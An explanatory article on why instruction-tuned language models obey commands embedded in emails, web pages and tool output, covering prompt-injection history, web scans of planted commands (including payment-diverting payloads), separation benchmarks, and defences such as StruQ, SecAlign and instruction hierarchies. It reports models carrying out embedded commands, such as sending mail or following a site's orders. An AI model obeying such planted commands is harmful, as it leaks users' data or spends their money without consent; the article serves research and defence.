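# Instruction tuning and obedience to commands embedded in untrusted text

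## How language models learn to follow instructions, and how commands reach them through documents

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that turns a language model, a program built to predict text, into an assistant that does what people ask. When a user gives the assistant an email, web page or file to summarize, the text can contain a command written by a stranger, and the model may carry it out even though the user didn't ask it to. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. It became a practical worry once companies began connecting models to mailboxes, browsers and payment systems, where a model that follows the wrong command can take harmful actions as well as produce bad text.

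### From predicting text to doing what people ask

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After "Please find attached the", a model trained on plenty of business correspondence will give "invoice" a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The error on a single token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. If that token is "invoice", a model that gave it a probability of 0.8 has an error of about 0.22, using natural logarithms, and one that gave it 0.1 has an error of about 2.3. Pretraining lowers the average error over trillions of tokens.

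Pretraining data includes many instructions, but the model learns only to continue them as text. Given an email and a request to summarise it, the model may produce a summary, but it may also produce a second request or a reply to the email, because any of these could plausibly come next on a web page.

Instruction tuning narrows this down. People (or other models) write examples that pair an instruction with a good response. One example might consist of a request for a one-sentence summary, the text of an email, and the response "The delivery has moved to Thursday." The developer trains the model on thousands of such pairs with the same measure of error as before, usually counting only the tokens of the response:

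loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the good response and x is everything before the response. In the example, x includes both the user's request and the stranger's email.

Many requests have no single right answer, so developers use preference training. Raters compare two responses to the same instruction and choose the better one. For example, they might prefer a summary that gives the new delivery date over one that mentions only the sender's good wishes. The developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices so that it can score each response. In a common version, the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores two points higher than B, raters should choose A about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses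 more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the raters' choices.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes the steps that led to high rewards more probable. The reward can come from a reward model or from an automated check. For example, a developer might ask the model to move a meeting in a simulated calendar and reward it if the calendar then shows the new time. This training suits assistants that have to act as well as write, because a program can often verify that they completed the task.

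### One stream of tokens

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as one long sequence of tokens, which the surrounding software assembles. The software puts a role tag before each message to label it as system, user, assistant or tool. The system message holds the developer's standing instructions, the user message holds what the person typed, and the assistant messages hold the model's own earlier replies. Special tokens, reserved symbols that only the software can insert, mark where each message begins and ends. If a user types characters that look like a special token, properly built software encodes them as ordinary text so that outsiders cannot forge a message boundary.

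Tools add a fourth kind of text. A tool is a program that the model can call to search the web, open a file, or read and send mail. The model writes a call in an agreed format, and the software runs it and adds the result to the same sequence as tool output. If a user asks an assistant with mailbox access to summarize an email, the sequence contains, roughly in order, the developer's instructions, the user's request, the assistant's call to open the email, and the email's full text. The model then predicts what comes next. Some simpler applications paste the email directly into the user message, so it is wrongly tagged as the user's text.

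In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a scan by the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) writes that a model reads instructions and data as one stream, and that nothing in the text marks which part may give orders. The second claim is slightly too strong, since role tags do mark the parts. But a tag is one more token in the sequence, and its influence depends on training. No separate mechanism stops the words of an email from affecting what the model does next, and one is hardly possible, because a model asked to summarize the email has to use those words. It is disputed whether developers can make the tags binding by training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. It is also disputed whether ordinary training rewards obedience regardless of who gives the order.

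### The email and the invoice

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read and send mail to summarise an email from a supplier. The email announces a new delivery date, and a line further down instructs the assistant to forward the user's latest invoice to an address outside the company. That line is an embedded command, which is an instruction contained in the material the assistant is asked to process rather than in the request itself.

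An assistant that obeys the line uses the sending tool to forward the invoice, and the summary the user sees may look normal. An assistant that ignores the line gives the delivery date and sends nothing, but the user never learns of the attempt. An assistant that reports the line gives the delivery date and adds that the email contained an order to forward an invoice, which it did not follow. Reporting usually serves the user best, because whoever wrote the email may well try again on a colleague.

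Real cases are less clear-cut. If the supplier had asked the user for a copy of the invoice, a good summary would mention the request, which is different from obeying it. An assistant might also refuse to process the email. That would keep the invoice safe, but it would be over-refusal, a failure to do something the assistant should do, and it would give any stranger an easy way to stop the user's mail from being useful.

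A user who writes "read the supplier's email and do what it asks" delegates some authority to the commands in that email. In October 2026, Andrews tested three models from the AI company Anthropic (Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) inside its coding tool, Claude Code. By default, the models noticed the commands planted in a website's responses and did not follow them. Once the user had asked them to do as the site directed, they carried out the commands in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are very few, and Signals Corps sells protection for AI agents, but the result is what one would expect. It also makes it hard to say in general that a model should never act on commands in documents, because sometimes the user has asked it to.

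Researchers score these experiments by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the embedded command. If testers run the invoice email 200 times and the invoice leaves the mailbox in 10 of them, the rate is 5%. Even at that rate, an attacker who sends 50 emails has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

The attack success rate does not distinguish between a model that ignores an embedded command and one that reports it. A model that cannot operate the sending tool also scores 0%, because it will never forward the invoice. A careful experiment therefore includes a control rate, the share of cases in which the model carries out the same command when the user gives it directly. A low attack success rate shows that a model resists embedded commands only if the control rate is high.

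### What counts as prompt injection

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI under the name "command injection". The same month a Twitter user used the phrase "prompt injection" when asking whether services built on OpenAI's model GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" that September.

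The first cases people discussed were direct prompt injections, in which the user types the planted command, usually against the developer's wishes. For example, a developer builds a translation service whose prompt asks for a French version of whatever the user enters. A user can then attack the developer by entering an order to do something else.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the command comes from a third party rather than the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. An attacker places commands in material that a model is likely to retrieve, and so can reach other people's assistants without ever talking to them. The attacker can leave the command on a public page for a search to turn up, or email it to a mailbox that a model processes. The study demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat (then running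 on GPT-4), code-completion tools and test applications. In Bing Chat's browser sidebar, text on a web page could affect the model even when the text was hidden from the user.

Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because a command in that text could control which other programs the model called. They also anticipated an attack much like the invoice email, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data, and sends mail accordingly. In another of their threats, a command copies itself into outgoing mail and spreads from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm. Their definition is still used, although the systems they attacked are long gone.

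Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own rules. Developers train models to refuse or limit harmful requests no matter who makes them, and a jailbreak tries to get around this safety training. For example, a user might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, which doesn't require any text from a third party. The command in the invoice email is wrong only because of where it came from, since forwarding an invoice is an ordinary act that the assistant should perform if its user asks. A model that refuses every dangerous request could therefore still forward the invoice.

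Usage varies. Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, which blurs the distinction between injection and jailbreaking. An attack can also combine the two, as when a stranger's email tries to make the assistant do something it would refuse to do even for its user. The distinction still matters because a defence against one may not help against the other.

### Embedded commands on the public web

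For some years, almost all the evidence came from researchers who attacked systems to test whether the attacks would work. Several teams have since searched for commands that other people had planted.

Google searched for embedded commands in successive monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, each containing two to three billion pages. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and checked the remaining cases by hand. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases grew by 32%. Google published only the percentage, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of what the team found was pranks, experiments, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business. The few attempts to steal data were crude. The archive leaves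 out most social media, so the search may have missed a good deal.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) processed 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed embedded commands on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Two further sources, which index servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 commands on 11,722 pages. This total is best read as a minimum, because the method relies on a list of known phrases and misses commands in unfamiliar wording and many in languages other than English. About 87% of the commands were invisible to a human visitor. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already carried a command at that time.

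Few of the people who planted them look like thieves. The operators of the websites themselves had placed 78% of the commands, often to keep automated visitors away from their content. Some commands served more than one aim, so the counts overlap:

| Aim of the command | Commands found |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the system that processes the page, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Restricting the reuse of personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
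| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

A site owner who wants to keep scrapers out has a more sympathetic motive than a fraudster, but to the user the mechanism is the same. In both cases, a stranger uses text to try to replace the task the user set.

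Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the commands worked. They took 100 commands, presented the page containing each one to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. Across the 5,200 runs, small open models followed the embedded command 4.2% of the time and closed-source models 0.6% of the time (5 of 800 runs). The rate for small models rose to 8% when they received the page as plain text, probably because removing the markup also removes the signs that a line was hidden from human visitors.

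When models received the full raw response from the server, obedience across all models fell to 0.2%. The missing control rate matters here, because about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, mainly when the input was too long, and these failures count as runs in which the attack did not work. The testers separately recorded whether models reported the command. Closed-source models did so in 25% of runs and small models in 5%. In six runs, a model pointed out the command and followed it anyway.

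These rates are low, but most of the commands were not aimed at any particular model, and the task only let the model write text. An attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model, and deliberate testing gives higher rates. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an assistant that operates a web browser, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the product's protections and 11.2% with them.

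Later finds include more commands aimed at getting money. The security company Forcepoint published ten live cases in April 2026, in the same week as Google's scan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one of them gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, aimed at any assistant with access to a wallet. Forcepoint's researcher took the exact amount and steps as proof that this was more than a test. They are decent evidence of intent, but they don't show whether any assistant ever paid. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) noted that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw signs of organised tooling in the text that several sites shared. In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection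 in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, describes a command hidden in a US court filing as white text on a white background.

A scan published in October 2026 suggests that most commands aimed at AI systems are still pranks, at least in web server headers, the technical lines that a server sends along with a page and that browsers do not display. Andrews examined the headers of 217 million server responses and found almost 8,000 sites that addressed AI systems, nearly all of them to point to some other resource. Thirty sites tried to give orders, and 22 of those were pranks.

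None of these scans covers private mail, where the invoice email would arrive, and evidence from private mail is only beginning to appear. On 7 October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contain hidden instructions and are designed to manipulate both the recipient and the AI assistant that processes the message.

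## The view that training rewards obedience without regard to who gives the order

One explanation of why an assistant might forward the invoice is that developers reward models for following instructions, and almost every instruction in ordinary training data is one the model should follow. A model can therefore score well without learning to check who gave the order. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) call standard instruction tuning "a core contributor" to prompt injection.

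The argument has four steps:

1. Training changes a model only through the scores its responses receive.
2. In nearly all training items, the only commands are ones that a good response carries out.
3. On those items, a model that obeys every command gives the same responses as a model that obeys only the user, so the two receive the same scores.
4. Training therefore doesn't settle which of these models the developer ends up with.

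A stronger version of this view is that the model will come to obey anyone. That needs a further premise, because equal scores don't favour obedience over caution.

### What the loss measures

The instruction-tuning loss, −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), adds up errors only over the tokens of the target response. It has no term for who wrote each part of x, the text the model reads before it answers. The source of a command can affect the loss only if it changes the target response.

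A model might learn to follow any command in its input (the any-command rule), or to follow only the user's commands and treat everyone else's as information (the user-only rule). For simplicity, this example leaves out the developer's instructions, which would also count. If the user asks for a summary of an email that contains no command, both rules produce the same summary and so the same loss. More training examples of this kind would not favor either rule. The user-only rule gains an advantage only from examples in which someone else gives a command and the good response ignores it.

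The size of the advantage depends on how common such items are. If they make up a share f of the data, and the any-command rule adds c to the loss on each, the average losses differ by f × c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 training items contain an embedded command that should be ignored. Suppose also that on each of those ten, the loss is 5 units higher under the any-command rule than under the user-only rule, which makes the good response about 150 times less probable. Averaged over all the items, the difference is 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005. A model could reduce its average loss by the same amount by raising its probability for a single word in each response from 0.800 to 0.804. Training also uses small batches, and with 32 items per batch, about 97% of batches would contain none of the ten.

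The ten items can still affect the model even though their average effect is small, because the loss on each one is high and produces a large update when the item comes up. But the model could lower that loss by learning the user-only rule, memorising ten responses, or learning to ignore whatever phrases the ten commands have in common. All three lower the training loss by about the same amount, but only the user-only rule would protect the invoice from a command in new wording.

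### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The same reasoning applies when raters compare two responses. If the prompt contains no embedded command, neither response obeys one, so the rater's choice reflects accuracy or tone but not whose command was followed. Nothing in such choices trains a reward model to score obedience to embedded commands lower than obedience to the user.

Direct preference optimization, a common method that skips the reward model, has the same gap. Its loss for one pair of responses is

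loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. Both responses answer the same x, so the pair can teach the model about the source of a command only if one response obeys a command that the other ignores.

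Preference training could even reward the wrong behaviour. If a model is asked to summarise a document that contains a stray question, a hurried rater might prefer a summary that also answers the question, because it looks more thorough.

Whether reinforcement learning rewards a model that obeys embedded commands depends largely on what the automated check inspects. Suppose a user asks a model to move a meeting in a simulated calendar, and the model moves it but also forwards an invoice because a calendar entry contains an instruction to do so. A check that inspects only the calendar will still give full reward.

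Some commands in tool output are also worth following. An error message may include an instruction to install a missing package, and a coding assistant that follows it is more likely to finish the task. On such tasks, the any-command rule scores higher than a strict user-only rule, so training would favour obedience to tool output.

### How rare are commands that should be ignored?

The argument's claim about the data needs evidence, and there isn't much. Two public instruction-tuning sets, Alpaca and Dolly, provide some. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) built their training data from both sets and report that only about 40% of Alpaca's items and 43% of Dolly's include any text to process besides the instruction. The remaining items can't teach a model how to treat commands in documents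 because they contain no documents.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) notes that most work on instruction tuning and its evaluation assumes that instructions are clearly separate from the material to be processed. Deployed systems also take in logs, notes and leftover interface text, much of which reads like instructions. Neither source counts the training items in which a good response ignores a command, and large AI companies generally keep their training data private.

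Ordinary documents do contain commands, such as a recipe's instruction to preheat the oven. If the training response summarises the recipe, the model has been shown a command that it should not carry out. Such examples may be far more common than 10 in 10,000. But they also fit a rule of ignoring only commands that the model cannot carry out or that are plainly meant for a human reader. That rule would not stop the model from obeying the invoice command, which is addressed to the assistant and can be carried out with its tools.

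A model with tools can mistakenly act on a command meant for a human. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, simulated an email client with Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model. They told the model never to act on requests in emails and asked it for a summary. One ordinary email from a colleague, about a team-building event, asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the sending function.

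### Measuring whether a model separates instructions from data

If ordinary training leaves the rule open, one would expect many models to carry out embedded commands even when those commands are harmless and crudely inserted. Zverev and colleagues built a way to measure this. They describe a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They take a task s, a piece of data d and a short command x, which they call a probe, and compare the model's responses when the probe is in the data with its responses when the probe is in the instruction:

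separation = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

Each g(·, ·) is a probability distribution over possible responses, D measures how much two distributions differ, the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and E averages over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would respond identically in both cases and score zero. A model that never treated data as instructions would usually respond very differently in the two cases and score high.

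Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, because there are too many possible responses. Zverev and colleagues therefore gave each probe a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely otherwise. In *SEP Dataset*, Willison (2024) gives a simplified example in which the task is to modernise the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and the passage also contains a request to name the river that runs through London. If "Thames" appears in the response, the model has carried out the request.

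The practical score is then a ratio:

separation score = (cases where the witness appears only when the probe is in the instruction) / (all cases where it appears when the probe is in the instruction)

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instruction, and also answers 600 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 200/800, or 25%. The denominator excludes probes that the model fails to answer even when they are in the instruction. Zverev and colleagues also report the share of all probes that the model answers from the instruction, which they call utility. Utility is much like a control rate, except that the command comes from the developer's message rather than the user's.

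Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 test cases covering 30 kinds of task, from translation to legal analysis. GPT-4 generated 300 subtasks and the texts for them, and the researchers wrote 100 probes by hand. All the probes are simple general-knowledge questions, so a model can't pass the test by refusing harmful requests.

The nine models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are history. The researchers put the task in the system message and the data in the user message. They then trained the seven open models to ignore probes in data:

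| Model | Separation score | Utility | Separation after training | Utility after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 79.2% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | – | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 95.0% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% | 46.7% | 96.4% | 64.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 86.0% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% | 16.5% |
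| Starling (7B) | 14.0% | 86.9% | 95.5% | 77.4% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 30.0% | 50.4% | 96.1% | 40.7% |

Before the extra training, GPT-4 carried out about 79% of the embedded probes that it could answer when asked properly, and Phi-3-mini about 87%. Both rates are very high, given that no attacker had refined the probes.

The results also varied with factors other than the source of the command. GPT-4's separation score was 37.3% when probes were worded neutrally and 8.3% when they were insistent, although GPT-3.5's score hardly changed. GPT-3.5 scored 69.6% when the surrounding task was to process information and 39.8% when it was creative. A model that had learned to judge commands by source alone would have been less sensitive to tone and task.

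A model with a low score may still be able to tell task from data. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a prompt that marked the two parts and explained how to treat them, its separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, and its utility rose too. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage, since it helped write the dataset, and it still carried out hundreds of embedded probes. But it evidently had much of the ability already, and the prompt brought it out. Other models gained less. Phi-3-mini reached only 30.8%, and Gemma-7B did not improve.

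Training had a much more uniform effect. Zverev and colleagues used 10,000 items in which the text to be processed contained an extra command, and trained the models to prefer responses that did the main task and did not follow that command. In the invented example, this corresponds to raising the share of informative items from 0.1% to 100%. The average separation score of the seven open models rose from 37.5% to 96.0%.

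Their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, and Llama-2's fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. The utility test adds the probe to the task in the system message, so a good response has to carry out two unrelated instructions. A plausible explanation is that the models learned to ignore an odd extra question wherever it appeared, a rule that fits the new training data about as well as the one the researchers wanted. If so, the remedy had the same problem as ordinary instruction tuning, but in the opposite direction, and produced over-refusal.

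Newer open models still have this weakness. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and found that instruction-like passages in source text diverted them in more than 85% of attempts under most of the conditions tested.

### Obedience before and after preference training

Bolliger and Jäger's work allows a comparison between two phases of training in one model. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already instruction-tuned, and added special tokens to mark five ranks of source. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of good responses (the supervised phase) and afterwards on about 8,700 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At each stage they ran 1,500 cases from SEP and counted how often the witness appeared.

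They also scored the substantive responses separately, leaving out refusals and anything shorter than ten words:

| Version of the model | Probe carried out, all responses | Probe carried out, substantive responses | Share of responses that were substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in its usual chat format | 67.5% | 69.3% | 93.3% |
| With new special tokens, before further training | 57.7% | 47.6% | 72.5% |
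| After the supervised phase | 93.6% | 85.0% | 28.9% |
| After preference training with five ranks | 13.9% | 13.9% | 98.5% |
| After preference training with three ranks | 47.1% | 47.2% | 98.8% |

The main comparison is the fall from 0.936 after the supervised phase to 0.139 after preference training with five ranks. Two other variants with five ranks did slightly better. Bolliger and Jäger conclude that supervised tuning taught the model to follow whatever instruction stood out in the prompt, without teaching it to ignore instructions in the data. This is close to what the argument predicts, and chance variation among 1,500 cases cannot explain so large a fall.

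However, the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. After the supervised phase, 1,064 of the model's 1,500 responses were too short to count as substantive, because it had started answering the embedded question in a word or two and stopping. On a separate test of conflicting instructions, it returned nothing for about half the prompts. The fall is still steep among substantive responses, from 85.0% to 13.9%, but a model that responds this way isn't a good stand-in for instruction-tuned models in general.

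The placement of the probes was also a problem. Bolliger and Jäger put the task in the developer's message and the data, with its probe, in the user's message, where developers normally train models to answer questions. They left commands in tool output, where the invoice email would be, to later work.

The preference data included the kind of conflict that the test examined. In about 1,500 pairs, the developer's instruction conflicted with the user's, and the preferred response followed the developer. Of the 10,000 supervised items, about 500 paired a document containing a planted command with a response that ignored it, but only 250 had the user trying to override the developer. The two phases therefore differed in their data as well as their loss, and the difference in data could account for most of the fall.

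The run with three ranks supports the same conclusion. It also used preference training, but it merged the three highest ranks into one and left out the conflicts among them. The resulting model still carried out 47% of the probes, about as many as the model with the new tokens had before training. So preference training does not produce separation by itself.

The researchers also never put the probe in the instruction to see whether the trained model would still answer it, so there is no control rate. They trained only one model, once per setting. On a second test, which used attacks collected from an online game, the original model withstood 25.8% of attempts to make it grant access to an intruder, compared with 22.2% after the supervised phase and 89.6% after preference training with five ranks. This result makes it more likely that the effect is real for this model, but the difference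 in the data remains.

The comparison supports only the modest claim that this model learned to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's when trained on many direct conflicts between the two, but not when trained on thousands of ordinary instructions with a few hundred conflicts mixed in.

### Role tags carry some information about source

The view that training ignores the source of an order overlooks role tags. Modern training data consist largely of tagged conversations, and the tags are part of the model's input. A model can therefore learn that good responses usually carry out what follows a user tag and usually draw facts from what follows a tool tag. Using the tags lowers the loss, so training rewards some attention to the source.

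This objection is correct, but it doesn't defeat the argument. A model can easily learn from ordinary data how often commands appear under each tag, since user messages are full of them and tool outputs mostly contain facts. But to learn the user-only rule, it needs evidence of how to respond when a command does appear in tool output. Suppose a training set has 5,000 tool outputs and none of them contains a command. The model can learn from these that tool output is a source of facts, but not what to do when a search result contains a command to send an email. It might treat the command as one more fact, as the tag suggests, or carry it out because every other command in its training was carried out.

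The objection has more force against the experiments. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically train models to respond to user commands, so it is understandable that a model would carry out a probe in the user message. Two of the model families they tested, Gemma and Starling, didn't distinguish system messages from user messages, so the researchers had to add the labels as ordinary text. The low scores are relevant to simpler applications that paste documents into the user message, but they are much weaker evidence about a model that receives the same document as properly tagged tool output.

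Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI used hierarchy training for GPT-4o mini in 2024, so the claim that models are trained on almost no conflicts between sources no longer holds for at least some commercial models.

### What follows from the argument

When the any-command rule and the user-only rule give the same response to a training item, they have the same loss on it, and adding more such items will never favour either rule. The argument succeeds to that extent. If training data contain few commands that should be ignored, they do not determine which rule the model learns, and a developer has no grounds for assuming that a model that follows its users faithfully will ignore commands from everyone else.

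A model could reach the same loss by learning to obey only the user or by learning to obey any command, so the loss alone doesn't show that it will obey strangers. That prediction requires a further assumption, either that obeying any command is easier to learn, perhaps because the model doesn't have to track who wrote what, or that pretraining already inclines the model towards it. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither can be inferred from the loss.

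Some evidence also suggests that instruction tuning does not explain the whole tendency. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, complied with 65% of injected commands, while its instruction-tuned version complied with 28%. The closed-source models in the study by Khodayari and colleagues had learned to follow instructions, yet they almost never obeyed commands found on ordinary websites.

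If the problem is that the training data fit more than one rule, the obvious solution is to add examples where those rules lead to different responses. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 by training models on examples with extra commands in the data and responses that ignored them.

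## The view that models can be trained to weigh instructions by source

Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA have treated obedience to embedded commands as the result of a gap in the training data. On this view, developers can close the gap by adding examples where instructions from different sources conflict and the good response follows the source with more authority.

The case for this view is fairly strong. The software around the model can label each piece of text by source, using special tokens that a stranger can't forge, so the information a model needs can be included in its input. Models can evidently use such information, since GPT-4 ignored far more embedded commands once a prompt marked the data and explained how to treat it. Training on simulated conflicts between instructions has cut attack success rates on some tests from above 90% to a few per cent, and newer methods do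 this with little loss of usefulness.

Engineers have solved similar problems before. Early payphones carried the caller's voice and the signals that controlled the call on the same line, so a caller could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. Databases were similarly vulnerable to commands typed into web forms. Chen and colleagues recount in their work on StruQ that the lasting remedy in both cases was to send commands and data separately. The analogy is imperfect because a language model has to learn the separation that a database enforces in code.

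### Separating instructions from data

StruQ combines ordinary software with a change to instruction tuning. The software puts the developer's instruction and the text to be processed into separate sections, separated by special tokens. It also deletes any imitations of these tokens from the text, repeating until none remain. Each special token starts with the internal representation of the ordinary word it replaces, because the model did not learn a usable one from scratch.

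To build their training data, Chen and colleagues start from an ordinary instruction-tuning set and leave half of it unchanged. In the other half, they take the instruction from another item and add it to the text to be processed, while the target response still answers only the original instruction. For example, an item that asks for a summary of an email might now have a request for the capital of Peru at the end of the email, but its target response is still "The delivery has moved to Thursday." Items with no text to process stay the same. Only about 40% of items have such text, so roughly a fifth of the dataset ends up containing an embedded command. A model that follows any command is now penalized on about one item in five, compared with one in a thousand in the invented example above.

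They trained two pretrained models from 2023, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, so the results are history. The test command asked for a fixed phrase that never appeared in training, and the testers added it to 208 items:

| Attack | Llama, ordinary tuning | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, ordinary tuning | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Automated attack | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
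| Automated attack with full access to the model | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ barely changed the quality of ordinary responses. GPT-4 rated Llama's responses better than those of an older OpenAI model 67.6% of the time with StruQ and 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7% with StruQ.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), the first of three later studies led by StruQ's first author, Sizhe Chen, attributes StruQ's remaining failures to its loss function. For a training example with an embedded command, the loss is −log p(y⁺|x), where y⁺ is the response to the real instruction. Minimizing this loss makes y⁺ more probable, but the loss has no term for y⁻, the response to the embedded command. Because a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible texts, y⁺ can become much more probable while y⁻ becomes only slightly less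 so.

SecAlign therefore trains on both responses. It builds each item as StruQ does, then takes the answer to the real instruction as the preferred response and the answer to the embedded one as the rejected response. The original dataset already contains both answers, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is the one for direct preference optimization given earlier. With r(y) standing for the change in a response's log probability since before this training, it becomes:

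loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

At the start of training, both changes are zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With SecAlign's β of 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.08 if training raises the log probability of y⁺ by 5 and lowers that of y⁻ by 20. In Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected responses fell to about −140 with StruQ and to about −300 with SecAlign.

This greatly reduced the success rate of the strongest automated attacks. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, they succeeded 27% of the time with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign, and against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 45% and 8%. The hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. These are also small models from before 2025, and the scoring favoured the defence. An attack counted as successful only if the response began with the planted phrase, so a model that did its task first and then obeyed the command would have passed.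 The assistant in the invoice example could fail this way by writing a normal summary and also forwarding the invoice.

### More than two ranks

StruQ and SecAlign sort text into instructions and data, but a commercial assistant has several sources that can conflict, and most of them have some right to give instructions. An instruction hierarchy ranks these sources. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool output. OpenAI keeps the system message for its own rules and gives developers a separate message below it, while many other systems put the developer's instructions in the system message.

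Guo and others at OpenAI state the rule for applying this order exactly. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and go down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the i-th source's instructions allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if some response can satisfy it along with the higher-ranked instructions the model is already following. Suppose a developer limits replies to 50 words and a user asks for a French summary of an email. The model can follow both instructions by writing a short summary in French. If the email contains an instruction to write at least 500 words, the model ignores it because it conflicts with the developer's limit.

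Taken literally, however, the rule would let the assistant forward the invoice. The assistant can write the summary the user asked for and also follow the email's command, so the set of allowed responses isn't empty and the command counts. It is blocked only if a higher-ranked source forbids such actions or the model interprets a request for a summary as a request to do nothing else. Guo and colleagues note that conflicts often arise because a higher-ranked source has limited what the model may do. If no source has set the relevant limit, the ranking alone doesn't protect the user.

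The same difficulty affects the documents in which companies state how their models should behave. Bolliger and Jäger count five tiers of authority in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec and describe Anthropic's usage policy and constitutional principles as a similar set of tiers. The tiers determine which instruction takes priority when two conflict, but a model also needs to know what to do with an instruction in a search result or file when no higher tier has ruled it out.

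Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, deal with this by defining conflict more broadly. They call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it shares the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish. An instruction is misaligned if it opposes the higher-ranked ones or is merely unrelated to them, as when the customer asks the same chatbot to explain an equation from fluid mechanics. By this definition the invoice command is misaligned, because forwarding an invoice has nothing to do with summarising an email. The model should ignore misaligned instructions if it can and otherwise refuse.

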